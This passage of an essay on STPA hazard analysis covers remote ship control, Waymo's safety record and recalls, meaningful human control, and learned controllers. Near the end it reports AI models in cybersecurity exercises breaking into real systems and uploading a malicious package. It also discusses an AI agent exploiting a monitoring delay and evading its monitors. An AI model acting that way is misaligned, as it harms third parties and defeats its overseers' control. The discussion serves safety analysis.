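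This evidence is weak. The students had spent between 9 and 33 months at sea, none as officers, and they were judging a control centre that did not exist. As Man and colleagues acknowledge, they may also have seen crewless ships as a threat to their careers. Still, their answers suggest a difficulty for STPA. Ship sense is largely tacit, so an experienced officer may not be able to tell an analyst which cues a controller needs. Designers could identify these cues by removing them one at a time in a simulator and watching how well officers steer without them.

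### Hazard analyses of control centres on shore

Several groups have since applied STPA to remotely operated ships. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions in Remotely Operated Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed a simple structure with an operator, an interface and an autonomous controller. They started from four losses and twelve hazards and looked for unsafe control actions by each of the three. The operator might send no command because the information came too late, or might be unable to override the controller because the interface did not allow it. The interface might pass on an out-of-date command, so the ship turned for a situation that no longer existed.

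Their remedies include backup systems, faster feedback and a check that the operator's input falls within an acceptable range. The range check shows why an analysis has to be repeated after remedies are added. If an operator orders an unusually sharp turn to avoid a collision, the interface might reject it as out of range. The remedy for mistaken commands would then cause the other danger on their list, that the operator cannot override the controller.

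Many of the hazards Hasbullah and Theotokatos list, such as "navigation system failure", are faults in a single part, and the STPA handbook advises against defining hazards this way. They relied on published information and did not study a working control centre.

In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (January 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined ships that staff on shore can control but that still carry a small crew. They combined STPA with a classification of human error ranging from individual mistakes to supervision and company management. With help from five experts, they identified 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by the operator and 14 by the ship's own systems, and 42 factors that could cause them. Eight of these factors came from the classification of human error. The most frequent factors in dangerous sequences were an operator in poor physical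 or mental condition, an unclear division of tasks, and a damaged or sabotaged interface.

The unclear division of tasks is the most useful of these findings, because such a ship has controllers on board, on shore and in software, and each may leave an action to another. Less helpfully, Zhang and colleagues start by listing the absence of a crew as a hazard, which leads directly to the constraint that the ship must always have a crew. This may be sensible for the ships they studied, but it means the analysis cannot show whether a crew is necessary. They also point out that the analysis does not estimate how likely any of the 42 factors is. Both studies are best read as lists of situations to try out on real operators.

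### The international code for autonomous ships

Regulators now use much of this vocabulary. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. One of the code's stated objectives is to require human oversight and control "while ensuring effective collaboration between human operators and autonomous systems". This is the harmony argument in regulatory form, including the design claim and a version of the participation claim.

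The Code defines a "systemic failure" as one that can arise from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions. It cites the STPA handbook among the methods for assessing risk. Its standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Each ship needs a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely, and at least one fallback state, such as stopping or holding position, to enter if it leaves those conditions. People may control the ship from a remote operations centre.

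The Code also covers centres that run several ships. Each ship needs its own minimum staffing document, and the centre needs a master plan for keeping watch over all of them. Every flag state involved must approve the master plan. Without one, a company could count the same operator once for each ship. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Staffing must account for emergencies as well as normal operation. The chapters on staffing and approval do not set a maximum number of ships per operator.

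The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is still voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). Governments will first collect data on how it works, under a plan due at the IMO's safety committee meeting in December 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when on shore.

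### One supervisor and six ships

In the MUNIN project, each operator would look after up to six ships, and colleagues in a back office would handle complicated incidents. As in a control room that runs several oil installations, the main danger is that all the ships will need attention at once.

Suppose that each ship needs 10 minutes of help every 5 hours. The operator's average workload is

6 × 10 / 300 = 20%

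which sounds comfortable, since the operator is free for 48 minutes of every hour. Even so, ships sometimes have to wait. Each ship needs help for one thirtieth of the time, so if the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of the other five needs help when a new request arrives is

1 − (29/30)⁵ ≈ 16%

On a calm day, about one request in six reaches an operator who is busy, and the wait is usually less than 10 minutes.

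Now suppose that all six ships sail into the same storm and ask for help at once. The operator has an hour of work. The first ship gets help immediately, the last waits 50 minutes, and the average wait is 25 minutes. If *W* is the time a request spends waiting, the condition for leaving a ship unwatched becomes

*L* > *W* + *R*

With one minute for *R*, the automation on the last ship would have had to predict the problem 51 minutes ahead. At 15 knots, the ship covers nearly 13 nautical miles in that time. The storm that creates the queue also makes the ship's predictions less reliable, so *L* shrinks as *W* grows.

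A second operator would cut the longest wait to 20 minutes but would have almost nothing to do on most days. Pooling operators helps more. If ten operators share 60 ships spread over ten seas, the average workload is still 20%, but when a storm hits six of the ships, six operators can usually help at the same time. However, the operator who answers may never have seen that ship before. Pooling also fails if a problem affects every sea at once, such as a satellite fault or an error in shared software.

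#### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends an assistant a request for confirmation first. The company later said its taxis had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up, and taxis waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company suspended its service in the city during the outage.

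Each request was reasonable on its own. The rule behind them resembles the one at the English batch reactor, where the computer held everything still and called a person whenever it detected a fault. This is safe only if a person is free to respond and standing still does no harm. During the power cut, neither condition held. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43. If one assistant's 43 taxis all stopped at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last taxi would wait 21 minutes at its junction.

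More assistants would shorten the queue, but the company chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It gave the software information about power cuts so that the taxis could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This is probably the better remedy, because it works however many taxis are affected. It also removes a human check, so the software's judgement at dark junctions has to be good enough.

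### What Waymo's record shows about removing the driver

Waymo publishes more data than any ship project can yet offer. By the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's taxis | Human benchmark | Difference |
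|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo has to file with NHTSA, and the benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage data. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and publishes the data behind the comparison.

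The peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, about a fifth of the present total. It found significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmarks in all three categories, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures and lists the study among its own research.

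The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, or about three where average drivers would have had 58. A count that low could be partly luck, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than 58. A few crashes may also be missing from this category because the company had not obtained the police report, but adding even several of these would leave a large difference.

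The choice of benchmark matters more. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars as well as new ones, so the figures do not show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. The company has not separated out deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. The figures also leave out freeways.

Within those limits, the record is strong evidence against the participation claim for city driving, at least in the form that requires a driver in the vehicle. The taxis injure far fewer people than ordinary drivers do, with no one on board to take over. Human backups would have had few serious crashes to prevent and millions of miles in which to intervene wrongly. Under the condition for a useful check, they could easily do more harm than good.

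The record, however, measures the software and vehicles together with the remote assistants, the staff who maintain the cars and the managers who decide where and when they drive. No assistant could respond in time when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, so avoiding sudden collisions is probably due mostly to the software. An assistant who directs a taxi around a fallen power line may also prevent an injury, which counts towards the same total. To separate the software's contribution from the assistants', researchers would need to know how often the taxis request help, what the assistants answer, and what the software would have done without them.

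### What the crash figures leave out

Crash figures count losses but not hazards, and the events of November 2026 show the difference.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's taxis were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. Another taxi drove onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were slowing traffic to form a moving roadblock. There were no collisions or injuries, but California's motor vehicle department banned the taxis from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".

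Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Later in November the company issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One, for closed lanes, keeps the taxis off freeways until the company is confident that they can handle such closures. The other concerns taxis that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and that recall had no remedy at the end of November.

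The 95% figure does not address these concerns because it excludes freeways and near misses. Nor do eleven incidents without an injury show that the taxis are more dangerous than human drivers, because some human drivers also enter closed lanes and nobody has a comparable count. But the department had good reason not to wait for a collision with a road worker. The taxis all run much the same software, so an error in one is likely to recur in others that meet the same cones, whereas one driver's carelessness is little evidence about other drivers. The shared software also makes a correction quick to distribute. Remote assistance is of limited use here because a taxi that misreads a closed lane as open is unlikely to request help.

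#### A wrong answer about a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis had passed stopped school buses. Eleven months later, NHTSA was investigating whether the recall had worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

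In at least one case, a driverless taxi's software correctly flagged a possible school bus with active signals, and a person wrongly dismissed the concern. The NTSB investigated the incident, which happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The taxi had stopped near the bus, and its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with its signals active. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past while the bus was still loading children.

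Remote assistance is supposed to add human judgement where the software is unsure. Here the taxi was already in a safe state, and only the assistant's answer made it move. In STPA terms, the answer was an unsafe control action, although the assistant never touched the steering. The error could have come from a poor camera view, a hurried glance or a misleading question, and each would need a different remedy. A simple safeguard would be to require a second opinion before the taxi moves if the assistant says that the signals are off while the software still detects a flashing light. If the assistant says that they are on, the taxi would stay where it is. Waiting for a second opinion would cause a short delay, but it could prevent a child's death.

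### Meaningful human control

Cases where a remote assistant answers wrongly or a supervisor cannot answer in time raise the question of what people must be able to do before a company can claim they are in control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013 onwards, fearing that soldiers might merely approve whatever targets a computer proposed. The 2026 book *Safety by Design* applies the idea to industrial automation, where it means oversight by a person with the authority, information, time and means to change the outcome.

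Engineers can test each condition, and accidents and examples from other fields show what failing the test looks like:

| Condition | Practical test | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the person act without someone else's permission? | An operator who has to phone the owner before stopping a ship |
| Information | In a drill with a hidden fault, does the person notice it from the display? | The train attendant who could not see where the rear cars were |
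| Time | On the busiest day, does the person act before it is too late? | The supervisor with six ships in one storm |
| Means | Does the command work in the situation that calls for it? | The Ethiopian crew, who could not turn the trim wheel at high speed |

All four conditions must hold at the same time. A supervisor with excellent displays and full authority has no control over a ship that is fiftieth in the queue. Even together, the conditions are not sufficient, since the operator in Tempe met all four and was looking down. Companies therefore need to measure what supervisors do, including how often they approve plans that testers have deliberately made wrong.

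The tests also apply to the IMO's rule that a ship's master is responsible even when on shore. If the master can see the ship's situation and change its course in time, the rule makes the person in control responsible. If one master is responsible for several ships in the same storm, the rule creates what Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control takes the blame.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader account of human control, which does not require anyone to be at the controls. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as the presence of children near a bus. People must also be able to trace its actions to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. On this account, a taxi that reliably stops for school buses without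 asking anyone is under better human control than one that asks and gets a wrong answer, provided that someone at the company takes responsibility for its behaviour.

The broader account fits the design claim, while the four practical conditions apply only where the design relies on a person during operation. A company can reasonably choose either approach, but it can't defend a design by pointing to a supervisor who doesn't meet those conditions.

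#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law takes the narrower approach. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
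- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The measures must match the risk, the system's degree of autonomy and the setting where people use it. These duties cover information, authority and means fairly well. Time is only implicit in the word "effectively", so a company could give a supervisor a stop button for each of 40 machines but not enough time to reach the right one. A safe stop can also be hard to define. A taxi that halts at a dark junction may block a fire engine, and a ship that stops its engines in a storm may drift onto rocks.

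Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help manage road traffic or the electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The same agreement removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left it to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Act also leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment to separate EU laws, but officials writing new technical rules under those laws must take Article 14's requirements into account.

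## Limits for learning and autonomous systems

A company that removes the operator has to show that the machine is safe enough alone. According to Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, that means the machine must control hazardous situations at least as well as a human operator would. They add that doubts about perception, the part of the software that interprets sensor data, are holding back driverless cars. System theory helps designers work out what the machine must do, but it helps less in showing that the machine does it reliably, especially when the machine has learned its behaviour from examples.

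### Scenarios without probabilities

Suppose STPA shows that a driverless car may fail to notice that a motorway lane is closed for road works. One company's software makes this mistake at one closure in 100, and another's at one in 10 million. The two analyses could still contain the same scenario and the same requirement, that the car must not enter a closed lane, so a regulator deciding whether to license the cars would need other evidence of how often each one makes the mistake.

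In slides answering common questions about STPA, Leveson (2024) calls risk assessment "impossible" and responds to people who want a risk figure with "Why need it?" *AVIATE presentation* (2024), a set of slides in favour of the systems approach, makes the familiar objections that such figures assume independent failures and leave out accidents in which nothing fails. Engineers don't always need a figure. If they find that a train attendant can't see the rear cars, they can add a display without estimating how often trains stop short.

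This answer works well when the remedy is cheap and has no serious side effects, but less well when reducing one hazard increases another. Software that treats every stray cone as a lane closure will brake needlessly in fast traffic. Designers can't choose a sensible setting without some idea of how often the software would brake for a stray cone and how often it would miss a real closure.

Companies can measure some rates in service, but this takes a long time. In Waymo's human benchmark, drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. It would have to drive most of those miles on public roads. If it then changed the software, it would have to argue that the old miles still counted.

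*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that 59 staff members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended. They saw STPA as complementary to probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the likelihood of accidents from failure rates. Probabilistic risk assessment usually represents a plant in a typical state, and in American nuclear plants it had modelled software only very simply. STPA can cover unusual states and identify common causes that the risk assessment should include.

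The staff were less sure how to handle an application that relied mainly on the claim that STPA had found every significant hazard. They didn't know what further evidence to demand, and doubted that current ways of checking a finished design would be enough. STPA can produce the requirement that a car must recognise lane closures, but somebody still has to test how often the car recognises them.

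### Different analysts, different results

Every STPA depends on a control diagram that analysts draw. If they leave out the metro's control centre, they won't ask what happens when the attendant's radio fails. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls a method repeatable if different analysts reach the same results on the same system. It notes that analysts' perspectives affect the diagram, but leaves a study with several analysts to others.

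In the NRC workshops, Thomas randomly assigned staff to groups of two to eight and gave them two real nuclear systems to analyse. The groups didn't know that the original design teams had overlooked flaws in both. All the groups found real flaws, and groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results. This is some evidence that beginners can apply the method, though they could consult an expert in it. The consistency was Thomas's own observation, not a measured rate of agreement.

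Stricter tests have given less favorable results. Human factors researchers had analysts apply STPA and two similar methods on two separate occasions. STPA identified the most risks, but for all three methods, the analysts' agreement with their own earlier results and their accuracy against a benchmark were only weak to moderate.

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods on an imaginary workplace. STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis overall, with the most correct findings and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst used each method, so the STPA analyst may have been better at the job. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students found more software safety requirements with STPA than with two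 older methods, but took longer. Finding more is useful, but it doesn't show that two teams using STPA would find the same things. The fertiliser-plant trial can't show this either, since only one team used STPA.

Two independent teams can estimate how many dangerous scenarios they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all the scenarios, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. Together the teams found 65, so about 15 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some scenarios are hard for any team to find. For example, however many teams Shell had used at Moerdijk, they might all have assumed that ethylbenzene was harmless.

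Thomas expects the four formal classes of scenario to make the results depend less on the analyst. They give reviewers clear criteria for finding gaps, and could allow mathematical proofs that a set of scenarios covers every class. Such a proof would be useful, but only for what the diagram includes. The class "misleading feedback" covers every error by a sensor in the diagram, including errors nobody has thought of, but it doesn't cover a controller missing from the diagram.

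Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, accept that different analysts would produce different results, but reply that all qualitative safety methods involve judgement and that STPA makes the judgements open to inspection. This is the best defence of the method, because a reviewer can look at the diagram and ask where the control centre is. An engineer's unwritten opinion that the train is safe is much harder to check this way.

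Language models could serve as cheap extra analysts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through STPA's checklist of unsafe commands. Carlucci and colleagues also used them to suggest scenarios, but warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. Two runs of the same model are also likely to miss the same things, so an estimate of missing scenarios based on their overlap would be too low. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

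### How a learned controller misreads a lane closure

A driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway at night. A road crew has closed the lane ahead with a slanting row of cones. The road is wet, the cones are further apart than usual, and a lorry has knocked two of them over.

1. The cameras deliver clear images.
2. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled images, classifies the cones as roadside litter. It reports with high confidence that the lane is open.
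3. The planning program records the lane as open.
4. It keeps the car in the lane at 100 km/h, which would be correct if the lane were open.
5. The car enters the closed lane, where people may be working.

STPA describes this easily. The unsafe control action is that the planning program doesn't order a lane change or a stop while the lane ahead is closed. The cause is a false process model produced by misleading feedback. The software on Mars Polar Lander had the same problem, but engineers could trace that error to a written rule and change it.

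The network consists of a very large set of numbers, with no written rule about cones. A training program adjusted these numbers until the network's answers matched the labels. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that developers choose the data and the structure of the model, but don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what it learns.

Engineers can still experiment by varying the darkness, the rain and the spacing of the cones. They might discover that the network often makes errors when cones on a wet road are more than 15 metres apart. But they wouldn't know whether the spacing, the reflections or something else in the pictures causes the errors, so they couldn't be sure what the network would do with a combination they haven't tried.

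Engineers can also retrain the network on more night-time closures. But retraining may change the weights that the network uses for everything else. The new version might recognise these closures but brake hard behind a trailer loaded with cones. The engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests on each new version, even those the previous version passed.

#### Testing in place of reading the program

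Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt the method to controllers of this kind. They studied a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. There was no control logic for them to analyse, so they divided the mission into phases and tested each phase under increasingly difficult conditions. These are the results for flying around an obstacle:

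| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in its training. That conclusion is generous, because a 95% success rate means one failure in 20 flights. If they flew 20 flights at that wind speed, as in the tests they describe in detail, the true success rate could be as low as about 75%. Even with no wind, the drone sometimes came within 25 centimetres of a tree, which the requirements did not allow.

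The approach still improves on STPA alone because it measures success rates for the scenarios. It also uses the results to change the training, here by adding wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, though the paper doesn't report how the retrained drone performed. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that a simulator may not include every danger of a real forest.

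### Limiting the conditions of use

The wind limit follows the common engineering practice of using a machine only in conditions where tests have shown that it works. This is effective only if the machine or its operator can detect that conditions are approaching the limit and has a safe action available. A drone operator, for example, can measure the wind before take-off and cancel the flight if it is too strong.

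Road works are much harder to exclude. The car first has to recognise them, and a network that misclassifies a closure as an open lane will also fail to detect that the car is leaving its permitted conditions. The company needs a limit that doesn't depend on the network. It could exclude whole motorways, as Waymo did after its taxis entered closed lanes, since the car can identify motorways from a map. It could also use the road authority's list of closures, but that limit fails if a crew starts work without reporting it.

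### A simple controller that can stop the car

Designers of autonomous systems can borrow the idea of a process plant's automatic trip by letting a complex learned program drive while a much simpler one checks for danger and takes over if necessary. Engineers can read and test the simple program thoroughly even if they can't do this for the learned one.

For the car, the simple controller might use radar to look for solid objects ahead and brake if the car is about to come too close to stop. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration, the distance needed is

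*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 78 metres to stop, assuming a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the radar can detect a cone only 50 metres ahead, the controller has to keep the car below about 78 km/h to stop in time. On ice, where the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², the same car needs about 207 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so a controller that assumes a dry road will brake far too late.

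*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) addresses the related, more general problem of correcting the output of a learned perception program while the system runs. It uses a control invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can always stay within if given suitable commands. For the car approaching a stationary object, this could be every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop in time. Once the car leaves that set, no controller can prevent the collision.

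A simple controller of this kind needs its own sensor, the authority to overrule the learned program, and a safe state it can reach in time. It also works only against dangers that a simple rule can describe. It can enforce "do not hit a solid object" but not "do not enter a closed lane", because if the car passes between two widely spaced cones, the radar may detect nothing in its path until a worker steps out. Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise say that such safety wrappers work well for known hazards but struggle with behaviour that designers didn't anticipate.

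Choosing a safe state can also be difficult, because stopping may be right on an empty road but very dangerous in a fast lane with a lorry behind. The second controller adds interactions that need analysis, as Volvo's emergency braking did in Uber's cars. Even so, for collisions with solid objects, an independent controller is probably the most dependable of these remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

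### Checking assumptions in service

Some assumptions will be wrong at the start, and others will become wrong later. Leveson and Thomas's STPA Handbook has a chapter on leading indicators of risk, signs of growing danger that people can notice before an accident. The car's designers, for example, might have assumed that the network recognises every closure from at least 200 metres away. The company can record the actual distance each time. If the average falls from 300 metres to 220 over a few months, perhaps because road crews have started using a new type of cone, the company can act before a car enters a closed lane.

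But this average includes only the closures that the network recognised. If the network misses one completely, the car's records show an ordinary drive on an open road. The company therefore has to compare its records with an independent source, such as the road authority's list. Because managers may otherwise explain away each bad month, the company should also decide in advance what result would make it suspend the service, and give somebody the authority to do so.

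ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because a function isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The misread closure is a hazard of the first kind, since the cameras and computer worked but the network wasn't good enough. The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.

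STPA can help developers search for hazardous scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes studies that used it on lane-keeping systems and neural networks. But even under the standard, the developer still needs a numerical definition of acceptable risk and enough testing to show that the car meets it. The standard also provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios remain unknown.

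### STPA applied to AI systems

Several groups have tried STPA on AI systems beyond vehicles. Rismani and colleagues analysed three systems: a program that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin doses, and programs that generate images from text for storyboards. They found that STPA's basic steps worked with a few adaptations, and turned these into a guideline called PHASE for people without training in safety engineering.

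They had to define losses more broadly than injury and damage. For the image programs, they included losses of creativity and diversity. They also drew diagrams of the teams that build the systems and of the systems in use. A common weakness was a lack of feedback between the people who collected a dataset and those who later trained a model on it. Including the teams is sensible when a model is unreadable, because a team can change how it chooses and checks its data even if nobody can find the fault inside the network. The case studies show that STPA can produce plausible findings about AI, but they don't compare it with another method. Rismani and colleagues also say that their loss scenarios are not exhaustive.

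*UniSTPA* (2025), on driving systems, also covers the whole life of the system, from gathering data to putting it on the road. It goes further by analysing the model's internal layers. This could help to locate an error, but only if engineers can work out what a layer does.

Carlucci and colleagues studied an AI agent that writes and changes code inside the company that developed it. They applied STPA, with little adaptation, to a generic company reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, a safety team has the authority and a working command to shut the agent down, but gives the order only after the damage is done. The public documents included a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

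The analysis also used Hollnagel's functional resonance method to look for problems that build up through ordinary work. When the company installs a new model, the agent's abilities can change overnight, but the monitoring may still be adjusted to the old model. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may also check whether the code fits the explanation instead of whether the change is a good idea.

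Carlucci and colleagues give no probabilities for these dangers because, they argue, estimates from public documents would look more precise than the evidence allows. They leave the ranking to developers with internal data. They also note that the functional resonance method assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would be false of an AI system trying to evade its monitors.

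In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published an assessment of four incidents that test the false process model as an explanation for unsafe actions. During cybersecurity exercises, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic initially described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. It later concluded that the models had tended to discount or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. When researchers replayed parts of that incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much the same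 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic judged that it had pursued its task recklessly, so correcting its beliefs about its surroundings would not have been enough. A designer who attributes every wrong action to missing feedback would overlook this recklessness, although analysts using STPA also examine how a controller makes decisions. A working barrier between the exercise and the internet would have prevented the incidents regardless of what the models concluded.

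### Coordination while the system is running

All these analyses take place before or between periods of operation. In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that this is a basic weakness of STPA, which assumes that designers can identify most hazards and constraints in advance. Modern systems change while they run, and their controllers can develop conflicting views of the situation. Harel writes that keeping many controllers coordinated during operation "remains an open challenge". Listing unsafe commands doesn't solve this problem, and the lists become unmanageable as systems grow.

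One of Harel's examples is an accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2001. A soldier was using a satellite positioning device to direct an air strike. After a battery change, the device reset itself and gave its own position instead of the target's. It was working as designed, but its mode no longer matched the task.

Harel proposes making the current task, or "scenario", an explicit variable that all parts of the system share. The system would permit only the commands valid in that scenario. When the scenario changed, the parts would enter a safe mode until each had confirmed the change. At Kandahar, the device would have had to confirm that it was still in targeting mode before anyone could use its coordinates.

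Having humans and machines agree on the current scenario before proceeding is a good remedy for mode confusion, but it requires reliable communication and a safe way to wait. At Überlingen, a shared "TCAS advisory active" state might have stopped the air traffic controller from repeating his order, if it had reached his screen in time. But two aircraft on a collision course can't pause until everyone agrees. The agreed scenario can also be wrong. If a driverless car's network reports an open lane where there are road works, the whole system may adopt the scenario "normal driving", and the car will still enter the road works.

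Harel acknowledges that the proposal doesn't deal with defective sensors or software bugs, and that it still needs formal definition and testing. Harel's criticism of STPA is a little too strong, because analysts can use STPA to specify checks that run during operation, like the one in the newer TCAS software. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* uses an extension of STPA to study coordination between groups of drones and their operators in a Norwegian certification programme. It found unclear roles, poor communication and conflicting intentions, and derived design constraints and training from them. Harel is right that such an analysis does nothing during a flight unless somebody builds its results into the drones or teaches them to the operators.
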